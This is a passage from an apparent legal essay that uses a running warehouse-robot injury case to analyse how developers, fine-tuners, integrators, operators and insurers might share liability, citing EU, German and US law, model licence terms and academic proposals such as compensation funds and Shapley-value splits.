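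Recourse also fails if the other company has no money. Under German law, the remaining companies share the shortfall in proportion to their shares. If the robot had hit a visitor and the fine-tuner was bankrupt, the integrator and the operator would split its EUR 60,000 share in the ratio 5 to 2. In total, the integrator would then bear about EUR 143,000 and the operator about EUR 57,000.

### The waiver for small software suppliers

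Under Article 12(2), an integrator cannot seek recourse from a software supplier if it agreed by contract to waive that claim and the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than EUR 10 million. These figures include partner and linked companies, so a ten-person fine-tuner that belongs to a large robot maker would not qualify. A supplier that later outgrows the limit keeps its protection, although probably not for new weights it supplies after that.

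With a valid waiver for the fine-tuner, the integrator bears EUR 160,000.

The waiver does not affect the worker, who can still claim the full EUR 200,000 from the fine-tuner if its component was defective. The fine-tuner could then recover EUR 100,000 from the integrator and EUR 40,000 from the operator, but Article 12(2) gives it no right to pass on its own EUR 60,000 share. Each company's final share would therefore depend on which company the worker sued. A careful fine-tuner should also ask the integrator for an indemnity, a promise to cover such a loss.

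The waiver can fairly be criticized for letting a fine-tuner train a robot carelessly at no cost. But the integrator has to agree to the waiver, can ask for a lower price in return, and can test the fine-tune before selling the robot. Without the waiver, a claim for EUR 60,000 could bankrupt a ten-person company.

Large developers cannot use Article 12(2), but they can still try to limit what they owe an integrator through ordinary contract terms. Article 15 prohibits such limits only in relation to the injured person. An integrator might argue that Article 12(2) mentions only small suppliers because the European Union meant to stop larger ones from excluding recourse. That argument seems weak, since Article 14 leaves recourse to national law.

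### When the operator is the worker's employer

Where workers' compensation replaces claims against the employer, it can also prevent the integrator from recovering money from the employer. In Germany, an employer owes its injured employee damages only in narrow cases, mainly if it caused the accident intentionally. An employer that owes the worker nothing has no debt to share with the integrator, so the integrator normally cannot recover the operator's EUR 40,000.

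| Situation | Integrator bears | Fine-tuner bears | Operator bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recourse | EUR 100,000 | EUR 60,000 | EUR 40,000 |
| Valid waiver for the fine-tuner | EUR 160,000 | EUR 0 | EUR 40,000 |
| Immunity for the operator | EUR 140,000 | EUR 60,000 | EUR 0 |
| Waiver and immunity | EUR 200,000 | EUR 0 | EUR 0 |

The result in the last row is hard on the integrator, which pays for a manager's order it never saw. German courts have softened this result in negligence cases by deducting the employer's share from what the worker can claim from the other company. Here, the worker could claim only EUR 160,000 from the integrator and would have to rely on accident insurance for the rest. A court probably could not make this deduction under the Directive, because Article 13 forbids reducing a manufacturer's liability on account of a third party's act. The integrator could point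 out that Article 13 preserves national rules on contribution, but the better reading seems to be that the deduction is not such a rule, because it limits how much the worker receives.

Most American states also protect the employer from contribution claims, with some exceptions. Illinois allows them up to the amount of the employer's workers' compensation liability. New York allows them only if the worker suffered a "grave injury" or the employer promised an indemnity in writing. Losing an arm is a grave injury, but a fracture that heals is not. In a state with a rule like New York's, an integrator can protect itself by putting that promise in the sales contract. In Britain, where the worker can sue the employer, the integrator can claim contribution from the employer too.

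### What model licences and terms shift to the integrator

The model developer has usually set its own terms for the integrator, and they mostly protect the developer.

Customers who use Google's hosted planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, accept under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) that Google has not tested its robotics models with every make of robot, that it does not warrant that the models are safe, and that customers run their hardware entirely at their own risk. They also agree not to use the models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transportation and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), repeats this restriction.

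Read literally, this restriction covers almost any robot strong enough to hurt someone. Yet Google plainly expects some customers to use the model commercially. It asks for "discretion" before they do, and Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* exempt the model from a general ban on commercial use of previews when it is used on Google's enterprise platform. An integrator could reasonably argue that a warehouse robot with its own certified stopping system is not a safety-critical use of the planner. The argument would be weak if the integrator had relied on the planner to stop the arm. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to stop for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

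Customers must also accept Google's general API terms (Google, 2021). Where the law permits, these limit Google's total liability to the fees the customer paid in the six months before the event. An integrator that had paid EUR 3,000 in that period could recover no more than that from Google, whatever share of the EUR 200,000 a court attributed to the model. Business customers must also indemnify Google against third-party claims that arise from misuse, a breach of the terms or data the customer sends to the API. A robot constantly sends camera images, so Google could try to invoke this indemnity after many accidents.

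Developers of downloadable models take similar positions. The October 2025 version of the NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement (NVIDIA, 2025) offers the model "as is" and excludes liability to the user, including for negligence, unless the law requires otherwise. Its indemnity is broader than Google's because it covers any third-party claim related to the use or distribution of the model or of anything built on it. If a court ordered NVIDIA to contribute EUR 50,000 towards compensation for an injury, NVIDIA could ask the integrator to reimburse it.

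The indemnity might not hold in every case. American courts often refuse to apply an indemnity to the protected company's own negligence unless the wording is very clear, and German courts can strike out unfair standard terms even between businesses. But NVIDIA's licence is governed by Delaware law and gives California courts exclusive jurisdiction, so a European integrator would be contesting the indemnity in California.

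The same licence ends automatically if a user weakens a safety guardrail in the model without replacing it with a similar one. A fine-tuner whose harmless demonstrations reduced a model's caution around people could therefore also lose its licence. The integrator's higher speed limit would not trigger this clause, because the limit was in the controller, not the model. NVIDIA (2026) has issued a newer licence without the guardrail clause but with the same broad indemnity.

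NVIDIA also warns in its *Safety & Security* notice for GR00T N1.6 that the model is neither tested nor intended for mission-critical applications that require functional safety, and it leaves any extra safeguards to the user. Yet NVIDIA's *EARLY ACCESS* announcement for the next version, N1.7, promotes a licence for production use. Intrinsic, another robotics company, likewise uses its *Robot Operating Terms of Service* to make customers responsible for testing, monitoring and safely operating their robots.

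| Model | Terms | Warranty | User must indemnify the developer | Developer's liability to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (hosted) | Gemini API and Google APIs terms | None | Yes, for misuse, breach or data sent | Up to six months' fees |
| GR00T N1.7 (download) | NVIDIA Open Model License, according to its model card | None | Yes, for any third-party claim related to use | None, unless the law requires it |
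| Gemma 3 (download) | Gemma terms | None | No | None, unless the law requires it |
| π0.5 (download) | Apache 2.0 or Gemma terms | None | Only under Apache, and only if the user offers its own warranty | None, unless the law requires it |

The entries for GR00T and π0.5 are uncertain because different pages name different licences. In *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, hrayo712 asked NVIDIA why the code page for GR00T N1.7 named the open-source Apache licence while the model card named NVIDIA's own. For π0.5, Qualcomm's *Pi0.5* page lists Apache, but the copy described in Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* is labelled "gemma". The uncertainty could be expensive with GR00T, because Apache contains no general indemnity. An integrator should get written confirmation of which licence applies before it sells a robot.

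Licence terms can also bind an integrator that never dealt with the developer. The model page for *GR00T-N1.7 Unitree-G1*, which another party fine-tuned for a humanoid, requires anyone who wants the files to accept NVIDIA's licence. A company that builds this model into a robot would therefore owe NVIDIA the indemnity.

The warranty disclaimers, the exclusions of liability and Google's fee cap do not bind the worker. The indemnities remain valid between the companies as far as contract law allows, but they only shift the loss from one company to another after the worker has been able to claim compensation. A restriction on safety-critical use is also information about the product, so a court could weigh it in the developer's favour, as it would a plain warning that the model was not trained to stop for people.

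### How insurers treat AI-driven robots

If the integrator has product liability insurance, its insurer would normally pay the EUR 200,000 and take over the claims against the fine-tuner and the operator. A waiver reduces what the insurer can recover, so the integrator should get the insurer's consent before signing one. Many European policies also exclude liability a company accepts by contract beyond what the law imposes, so an indemnity to a model developer could be uninsured.

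According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers became less willing in 2025 and 2026 to offer "silent AI" cover, in which ordinary cyber and technology policies cover AI risks without mentioning them. Because insurers are changing each type of policy separately, a company may hold several policies and still have a gap between them. Some of the changes are in revised definitions, which a buyer can easily miss at renewal.

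The change most relevant to an injury is to general liability insurance, which normally covers harm to outsiders. In 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced an optional exclusion for losses "arising out of generative artificial intelligence", according to Jones Day (2026). The exclusion would easily apply to a language planner that writes instructions for a robot, but an action model is harder to classify. It turns random noise into a movement by much the same method that image generators use, so an insurer could call it generative, while the integrator could answer that a moving arm is not generated content. Integrators should settle this with the insurer before an accident.

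The insurer Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion, but wrote it for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Those policies mainly cover financial losses, so the exclusion would probably not affect the worker's injury claim. It could, however, leave a fine-tuner without errors and omissions cover if an integrator sues it over poor work. How widely insurers adopt such exclusions may depend on whether customers accept them at renewal.

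Even without an exclusion, it can be unclear which policy applies. Thomas Bentz, a lawyer quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, asks whether bodily injury caused by AI belongs under general liability or cyber cover. In Insurance Business' *Insurance wordings weren't built for robots that think for themselves*, Andrew Hill of the insurance broker WTW advises brokers to start with the exclusions and the events that trigger cover. If a robot hits someone after a faulty model update, the general liability and cyber insurers could each refuse the claim, saying the other's policy applies.

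*Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Shaik, 2026) describes a 2024 accident at a German car plant in which an AI-guided arm injured a worker. The robot maker, the AI vendor, the integrator, the plant operator and a parts supplier all denied liability, and the insurer relied on an exclusion for "autonomous decision-making errors". The claim took 14 months to resolve. Shaik names neither the plant nor a source in the abstract, so the account is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often such disputes happen.

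An exclusion makes it more likely that the integrator cannot pay the worker, although it does not reduce what the integrator owes. If every liable company is insolvent, Article 8(5) of the Directive allows member states to compensate the worker from a national scheme but does not require them to have one.

### Contract terms that make later attribution possible

An integrator that seeks recourse probably cannot use the Directive's disclosure rules, so it has to secure the evidence by contract. Standard terms offer little help. Google keeps paying customers' prompts and responses only for a limited period, and only to detect misuse or meet legal duties. Its general API terms also allow it to discontinue a service at any time without liability. Google launched Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 in April 2026, deprecated it on 31 August and now lists it as shut down, according to its *Gemini Robotics ER*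 guide. If an accident had happened that summer, investigators might have had only weeks to replay it on the same model.

Contracts between the developer, the fine-tuner, the integrator and the operator should therefore include these terms:

- **Version freezing.** The developer and the fine-tuner keep every version that ran on a customer's robot, with its hash and the software needed to run it, for at least the ten years in which an injured person can normally claim. A model with five billion parameters takes up about 10 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so storage is cheap. Keeping suitable processors available for a hosted model will cost more.
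- **Log access.** Each company saves the inputs, outputs and random seeds that pass through its layer, and locks them as soon as another company reports an accident. The fine-tuner also keeps its demonstrations. This needs an express promise, because on Google's tuning service, for example, deleting a tuned model also deletes the data used to tune it.
- **Notice of model changes.** The developer announces each change early enough for the integrator to repeat its tests with a dummy, and lets it stay on the old version until it has finished. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) already require anyone who passes on modified files to mark them as modified, but a label does not tell the integrator whether the robot still stops in time.
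- **Joint investigation.** The companies name a neutral laboratory in advance and agree on reference versions for their layers. The laboratory may test hosted weights on the developer's machines, despite any ban on reverse engineering. Its findings bind the companies when they divide the cost but do not bind the worker.

It would also help if the companies agreed that a company that loses its records must prove, in any recourse claim, that its layer was not at fault. Otherwise a company could benefit from losing its records.

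A large robot maker may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small integrator will usually have to accept a developer's standard contract. The integrator can still keep the exact weights and logs itself by downloading a model instead of using a hosted one. It can also put the same terms in its contracts with the fine-tuner and the operator, where it has more bargaining power.

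## Choosing a general rule for apportioning responsibility

Courts in Germany, Florida and China could each divide the EUR 200,000 differently, and scholars disagree about which rule the courts should follow. They disagree mostly about which company could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, which one can find out what went wrong, and which one has the money or insurance to pay. In the running case, these may be different companies.

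### Whether the law leaves a gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally answer for a machine because they control it and can roughly predict what it will do. The makers of a learning machine may be unable to do either, so Matthias thought it unfair to hold them responsible for everything it does, and there may be nobody else to hold responsible. The running case fits this description in that no engineer wrote the movement that struck the worker. But the gap there is small, because people chose the higher speed limit, the empty aisles and the words "without pausing", and they could have foreseen that a fast arm might hit someone. It would be larger if careful training had produced a sudden movement that no test had shown.

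The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried more about blame falling on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. In the warehouse this could be the shift manager who typed the order, or an employee the operator had told to watch the robot. Watching a robot is hard. The JOLT Digest, an online publication of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant followed a robot during a simulated fire, although it had malfunctioned earlier. The article would instead require the deployer to make real collaboration between person and machine possible, and the developer to show that the system is robust.

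Custers and colleagues count both problems as liability gaps, meaning results that do not match anyone's moral responsibility. They also include cases in which several parties are liable but escape by blaming one another, and cases in which each party relies on whichever body of law suits it best. The warehouse companies would probably try both of these tactics.

Others reply that existing law can deal with these accidents. *Just Strict Liability* argues that tort law is fully equipped for disruptive technologies. On this view, someone who hands a machine a task that calls for human attention to other people wrongs those the machine hurts, even if the decision was reasonable, and strict liability is the proper response. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 judgment in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions. An algorithm had produced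 them, but Google had a duty to act once it knew about them.

The replies seem right about the worker, who can claim from the integrator under the EU's product liability rules without solving Matthias's puzzle. They are less convincing about cost. Andrea Bertolini, an Italian law professor who has written two studies on AI liability for the European Parliament, accepts that general rules can be extended to new kinds of harm, but thinks that doing so is slow and expensive and makes outcomes hard to predict.

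### Who should pay the worker first

The simplest principle is that the party in control of a risk should be liable for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2020) proposed strict liability for whichever party can best control and manage the risk, so that the injured person has one company to sue. In the running case, that party would most likely be the integrator, which chose the model, set the speed limit and could have tested the whole robot with a dummy. But the operator controlled the aisle and could have kept people out of it. Unless the law names the responsible party in advance for each kind of machine, the worker might have to win a dispute over who had control before receiving any compensation.

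Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor, is the best-known defender of putting liability on the manufacturer. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018) sets out the economic argument. Users had most of the control over older machines, but every unit in an autonomous fleet runs the same algorithms, and the manufacturer determines how they behave. The manufacturer is therefore the "cheapest cost avoider" and may be the only party able to prevent accidents. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, also see autonomy as moving control from users to producers.

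The argument is weaker for a robot that takes instructions in ordinary language and that customers can retrain, because two robots of the same model may then behave quite differently. It can also justify holding the model developer responsible instead of the integrator. Suppose the developer could train its model to stop near people for EUR 2 million, while each integrator could add a separate stopping system for EUR 50,000. With 100 integrators, the separate systems would cost EUR 5 million, so the developer could prevent the accidents more cheaply. With 20 integrators, they would cost EUR 1 million, which is less than training the model. A court hearing a case about one warehouse accident would struggle to determine who could have prevented such accidents at the lowest cost.

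Some reformers want to start with the developer. A model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would treat developers of frontier models as manufacturers unless a third party had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability along the supply chain. In the warehouse case, the developer would argue that the fine-tuning was a substantial alteration.

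*Liability for Robots* proposes making operators and victims responsible for their own negligence, and the manufacturer strictly liable for accidents in which neither was negligent. This "manufacturer residual liability" is meant to keep people careful while giving manufacturers a reason to research safer robots. It works less well when the manufacturer was careless too. If a court found the order to clear the aisle "without pausing" negligent, the operator might have to pay for an accident that the old speed limit would probably have prevented.

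### The case for a strictly liable operator

In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, Bertolini (2025) argues for strict liability for high-risk AI, with a single responsible operator. The idea builds on a European Parliament resolution from October 2020, which proposed that operators of high-risk AI could escape liability only in cases of force majeure, meaning extraordinary events outside anyone's control. Operators would have had to carry insurance and would have owed up to EUR 2 million for a death or injury. The resolution defined operators to include both the company using the AI and a company that kept supplying data and technical support, so the developer of a hosted model might also have been an operator.

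Bertolini wants to remove this overlap. The last professional party to use the AI before it hurt someone would pay, whatever had caused the accident. In the running case, that is the warehouse company. It knows least about the weights and could not have corrected them, which looks like a serious objection to making it pay. Bertolini answers that the operator can insure itself, raise its prices a little and recover money from its suppliers. A company that has paid for many similar accidents can also combine its claims against the supplier, while one injured person may find a lawsuit over a design defect too expensive.

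Bertolini separates having to pay from being to blame, so this rule need not turn the operator into a moral crumple zone. A large warehouse company can absorb a bill of EUR 200,000 much more easily than a shift manager can bear the blame for a broken arm. The rule's scope is a bigger difficulty, because the warehouse robot's AI is probably not legally high-risk and so might not be covered. Bertolini recognises this problem and gives the example of two similar industrial robots, only one of which must have a third-party assessment.

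Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, reaches a similar result by treating the machine as a legal agent but not a legal person. The deployer would be liable for the machine's wrongs much as an employer is liable for an employee's. The Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies, which advised the European Commission, kept separate strict liability rules for operators and producers.

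Wagner and Bertolini disagree about what liability is for. The cheapest-cost-avoider argument assumes that companies make safer products when they have to pay for accidents. Bertolini finds no evidence that product liability has increased spending on safety, and thinks safety regulation and concern for reputation influence companies more. If that is right, the law should hold liable whoever can compensate injured people at the lowest cost. However, Bertolini reports that few people won cases under the old Product Liability Directive. Manufacturers therefore faced little liability, so the lack of an observed effect is weak evidence of how they would respond to a stronger rule.

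### One enterprise, or one fund

In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), the American law professor David Vladeck proposes common enterprise liability for the rare driverless-car accident that nobody can reasonably trace to a defect or a human mistake. He expects ordinary product liability to handle most accidents, including many whose exact cause remains unknown. For example, engineers never identified a specific defect behind the sudden acceleration of some Toyotas, but an Oklahoma jury still awarded $3 million, and Toyota moved to settle about 400 other injury claims.

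In such a case, the companies that designed, programmed and built the machine would be jointly and strictly liable, even if they had never worked together directly. Vladeck gives four reasons:

- A blameless person should not have to bear the loss.
- The companies can spread the cost through their prices.
- Money is better spent on compensation than on lawyers and experts.
- A predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an uncertain search for fault.

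Making the car manufacturer pay alone would be simpler, but Vladeck points out that the parts most likely to fail without a trace may come from other companies, and the manufacturer could not recover anything from those companies without proof of a defect. An integrator that uses a hosted model is in much the same position.

In the running case, the developer, the fine-tuner and the integrator would belong to the enterprise, but the operator would not, since it only used the robot. The limits of an enterprise are hard to define, however. Google published Gemma3, another company built a robot model on it, and an integrator that neither of them knows may have put that model into a machine. These companies hardly seem to be working "to a common end".

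Bertolini's first objection to joint liability is that it presupposes that each party is at least partly liable, which may be unknown after an AI accident. In the classic puzzle, two hunters fire at once and either bullet could have hit the victim. Bertolini instead compares AI accidents to not knowing whether the victim died from a gunshot, a wolf or a falling branch. Good logs and replays weaken this objection, and in the running case they would rule out most causes that involve none of the parties.

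The second objection is that every company will insure against the whole loss. Suppose 10,000 robots injure five people a year and each injury costs EUR 200,000. The expected cost is EUR 100 per robot per year. If three companies each bought full cover, they could together pay EUR 300 per robot. Insurers that expected to recover money from one another would charge less, but each would still have to investigate and administer the same risk.

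A compensation fund avoids both problems. The European Parliament has been the idea's most prominent supporter. Its 2017 resolution on robotics advocated mandatory insurance and compensation mechanisms alongside strict or risk-based liability, according to CADE's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. Vladeck mentions a working example, a fund the United States created in 1986 for children injured by certain vaccines. A tax on vaccine sales finances it, and families who find the compensation inadequate can still sue the manufacturer.

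A levy of EUR 100 per robot per year would cover the five injuries, before administrative costs. The worker would get the money without having to identify a faulty layer, even if every company in the chain had gone bankrupt. But a careful integrator would pay the same levy as one that had raised the speed limit, and nobody would need to investigate the accident. Charging higher levies for robots with worse records and letting the fund take over the worker's claims would both help. No-fault schemes also have a mixed record. Vladeck notes that American no-fault car insurance, which was supposed to save money on litigation, has not worked as its supporters expected.

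### Sharing compliance between developer and fine-tuner

These rules mostly determine who pays first. Who pays in the end often depends on how the law treats fine-tuning, which the EU's rules for general-purpose models leave partly open. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines do not specify who is responsible for modifications too small to create a new model, which would include almost every robot fine-tune. The law firm reads this omission as implicitly suggesting that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make.

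Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance", in which each company checks the part it controls. The developer tests the base model on standard benchmarks and publishes its behaviour and known risks. The fine-tuner repeats those tests on the modified model, examines any differences, and then tests the model in the setting where people will use it. To decide what to test, companies would use failure mode and effects analysis, which ranks possible failures by how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect they are. Engineers commonly score each from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores. Hitting a person might get 9 × 4 × 8 = 288 and dropping a crate 3 × 6 × 2 = 36, so a fine-tuner with a limited budget would first test whether the robot hits people.

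Hacker and Holweg would also replace the choice between full provider duties and none with duties that depend on the extent of the modification. A company making a substantial modification would have to evaluate the risks before release. For a minor one, it would need only an internal analysis of the consequences and some documentation. Small companies could use simplified procedures but would keep their ordinary liability.

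The warehouse fine-tune should count as substantial, because even accurate recordings of fast work in empty aisles can be dangerous to train a robot on. Hacker and Holweg do cite well-curated industrial data as an example of training data that usually raises no major concerns, and this may be true of a chatbot for engineers.

Their comparison with a saved copy of the base model would also determine which of the two companies is liable. If both contributed to the harm, they may be jointly and severally liable, and would then use the same comparison to divide the damages between themselves.

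Someone therefore has to keep the original model. Hacker and Holweg suggest a voluntary repository where developers deposit reference copies. If a developer had not deposited one, a court would presume that the model was defective or the developer was at fault. The developer could rebut this by showing evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. The presumption would need new legislation, but it seems one of the most useful ideas in this debate, particularly for hosted models that disappear within months.

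Another part of the proposal fits robots less well. Hacker and Holweg want every company that becomes a "new provider" under the AI Act to count automatically as a "new manufacturer" in product liability law. For machinery, however, that law takes its definition of a substantial modification from the Machinery Regulation.

### Fine-tuning as a change of capability

Leyi Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, goes further and gives the fine-tuner a liability of its own. Zhang objects that the law still treats fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model. In Zhang's view it is "capability reconfiguration", because it changes the limits of a model's behaviour, its risks and the settings it suits. The proposal has five elements, which would affect the warehouse fine-tuner roughly as follows:

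1. Attribution depends on control over the model's capabilities. The fine-tuner chose the demonstrations, so it would answer for what they taught the model, even though it never owned or operated the robot.
2. A dynamic duty of care covers the whole life of the fine-tune. The fine-tuner would have to take care when collecting data and training, and perhaps also after delivery, for instance if it learned that the integrator had raised the speed limit.
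3. Data has its own liability regime. The worker could challenge the choice of demonstrations directly, without first showing that the finished weights were defective.
4. An objective standard of foreseeability applies when fine-tuning expands what a model can do. The fine-tuner could not defend itself by saying that it never thought about people in the aisle if a competent company would have.
5. The fine-tuner must disclose risks and keep records. A note that every demonstration took place in an empty aisle might have prevented the accident, and the stored files would help investigators afterwards.

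Zhang also describes four risks that fine-tuning creates: bias compounding, capability spillover, deployment mismatch and liability fragmentation. The running case clearly involves the last two, since a model trained in empty aisles was deployed in occupied ones and four companies can blame one another. According to Zhang, the EU has begun to move towards this approach through the AI Act's rules on substantial modification, while China's rules on generative AI provide a basis for it but no specific way to attribute liability.

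The fifth element is the easiest to defend, because disclosure takes little effort and only the fine-tuner has the information. The first is more doubtful, because a fine-tuner that adapts a hosted model through the developer's service may control the demonstrations but not the training method, and may never see the weights. It may also be a ten-person company. Separate liability gives the fine-tuner a good reason to be careful, but an injured person would need someone else to sue if the fine-tuner could not pay.

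### Shaik's framework and the German accident

Shaik proposes a Risk-Proportional Liability Framework for industrial robots. It divides liability according to who could have prevented the harm, who could have anticipated the failure, and who knew about limitations unknown to the others. Companies could adopt it in their contracts without waiting for new laws.

The third principle is the most useful addition. If the developer knew that its model did not stop for people and kept quiet, its share should rise even though the integrator had more control over the robot. The size of the increase depends heavily on the weight given to knowledge. If the companies agreed that knowledge decides one third of the cost, and only the developer knew, the developer would owe about EUR 67,000 on that ground alone. If knowledge counted for one tenth, it would owe EUR 20,000. Companies would have to settle these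 weights before an accident, because they would not agree on them afterwards.

Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi (2026), in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, also want manufacturers and suppliers to agree in their contracts how to apportion responsibility, but would calculate the shares from a formal causal model. They combine actual causality with a measure of how far a system is from breaking a specified requirement. This should reduce arguments about weights, although the companies would still have to agree on the requirements.

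In the German car-plant accident that Shaik describes, the arm's estimate of a component's orientation was wrong, and each company had a defence. The arm met its mechanical specifications, the vision model met the accuracy its contract required, the integrator had followed the vendor's guide, the plant had followed the integrator's safety advice, and the component was within tolerance.

The account remains undocumented, and it is puzzling that the claim reportedly took 14 months. An injured employee in Germany would normally receive statutory accident insurance benefits whether or not any of these companies accepted liability, so the delay could concern only losses that the insurance didn't cover. The account is still useful as an illustration, because the arm could have hit someone even if every company had kept its promises.

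### Two hard cases

The first hard case is the fault from the crossed training, which appears only when base A and the fast demonstrations are combined. It raises the contact rate from 3% to 30%. Suppose the operator's order was harmless and nobody disputes the speed limit.

In the second case, nobody breached a duty. The developer disclosed the model's limits, the fine-tuner included dummies in the demonstrations, the integrator kept the old speed limit and tested the robot, and the operator gave an ordinary order. The contact rate was 3%, and the worker was harmed by chance.

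| Rule | Who pays first for the combination | Who pays first if nobody breached a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Party with most control | Probably the integrator | Probably the integrator |
| Manufacturer of a defective robot | Integrator | Nobody, if the robot was as safe as people can expect |
| Manufacturer residual liability | Integrator | Integrator |
| Strictly liable operator | Operator | Operator |
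| Common enterprise | Developer, fine-tuner and integrator | Developer, fine-tuner and integrator |
| Compensation fund | Fund | Fund |
| Fault only | Whoever should have tested the combination | Nobody |

Hacker and Holweg's comparison works poorly in the first case. An unmodified base model may be unable to control this robot, so the nearest substitute is base A fine-tuned on careful demonstrations. That test would clear the developer and leave the fine-tuner solely liable, but testing the fast demonstrations on base B would clear the fine-tuner just as convincingly. Their category of joint contribution suits this case better, but investigators would reach it only by running the crossed test. Zhang's approach would also tend to focus on the fine-tuner, although the foreseeability standard might protect a fine-tuner whom the developer had misled about base A.

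The Shapley value would split the 27 extra percentage points evenly, because each component adds nothing if it goes in first and all 27 points if it goes in second:

½ × 0 + ½ × 27 = 13.5 points each.

Each share of the EUR 200,000 is therefore (13.5/30) × 200,000 = EUR 90,000, which leaves EUR 20,000 for the risk that remained in every version. This even split ignores who could have discovered the problem. The fine-tuner was the first to have both the base model and the demonstrations, and the integrator was next. The developer may never have seen the two together. It would make more sense to charge most of the loss to the companies that could have tested the combination, unless the developer concealed what its model could not do.

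In the second case, every rule based on fault leaves the loss with the worker, except for any part that accident insurance covers. Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* defends fault as the general rule and argues that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability. Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence leads to the same result. The newer proposals may not help the worker much either. Zhang's duty of care and Hacker and Holweg's duty to do what is reasonable would both be satisfied. Control is the only one of Shaik's principles that clearly points to a company. Huberman's rule covers "tortious harm", so the operator might owe nothing if a human making the same movement would not have been careless.

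Vladeck also considers letting the injured person sue the machine itself, which would then need its own insurance. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares this to maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach. The comparison makes sense for a software agent that keeps paying for its own servers after its owner has died. It fits a warehouse robot less well because the robot has a known owner and manufacturer, and selling a used one might raise much less than EUR 200,000.

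Manufacturer residual liability handles the second case best, provided that the operator's negligence does not release a careless manufacturer. The integrator is the only company that sees the whole robot before the sale, and it can add the expected EUR 100 a year to the price. The integrator would have no fault-based claim against the others, since none of them did anything wrong. The developer and the fine-tuner would share the cost only if they had agreed to in advance.
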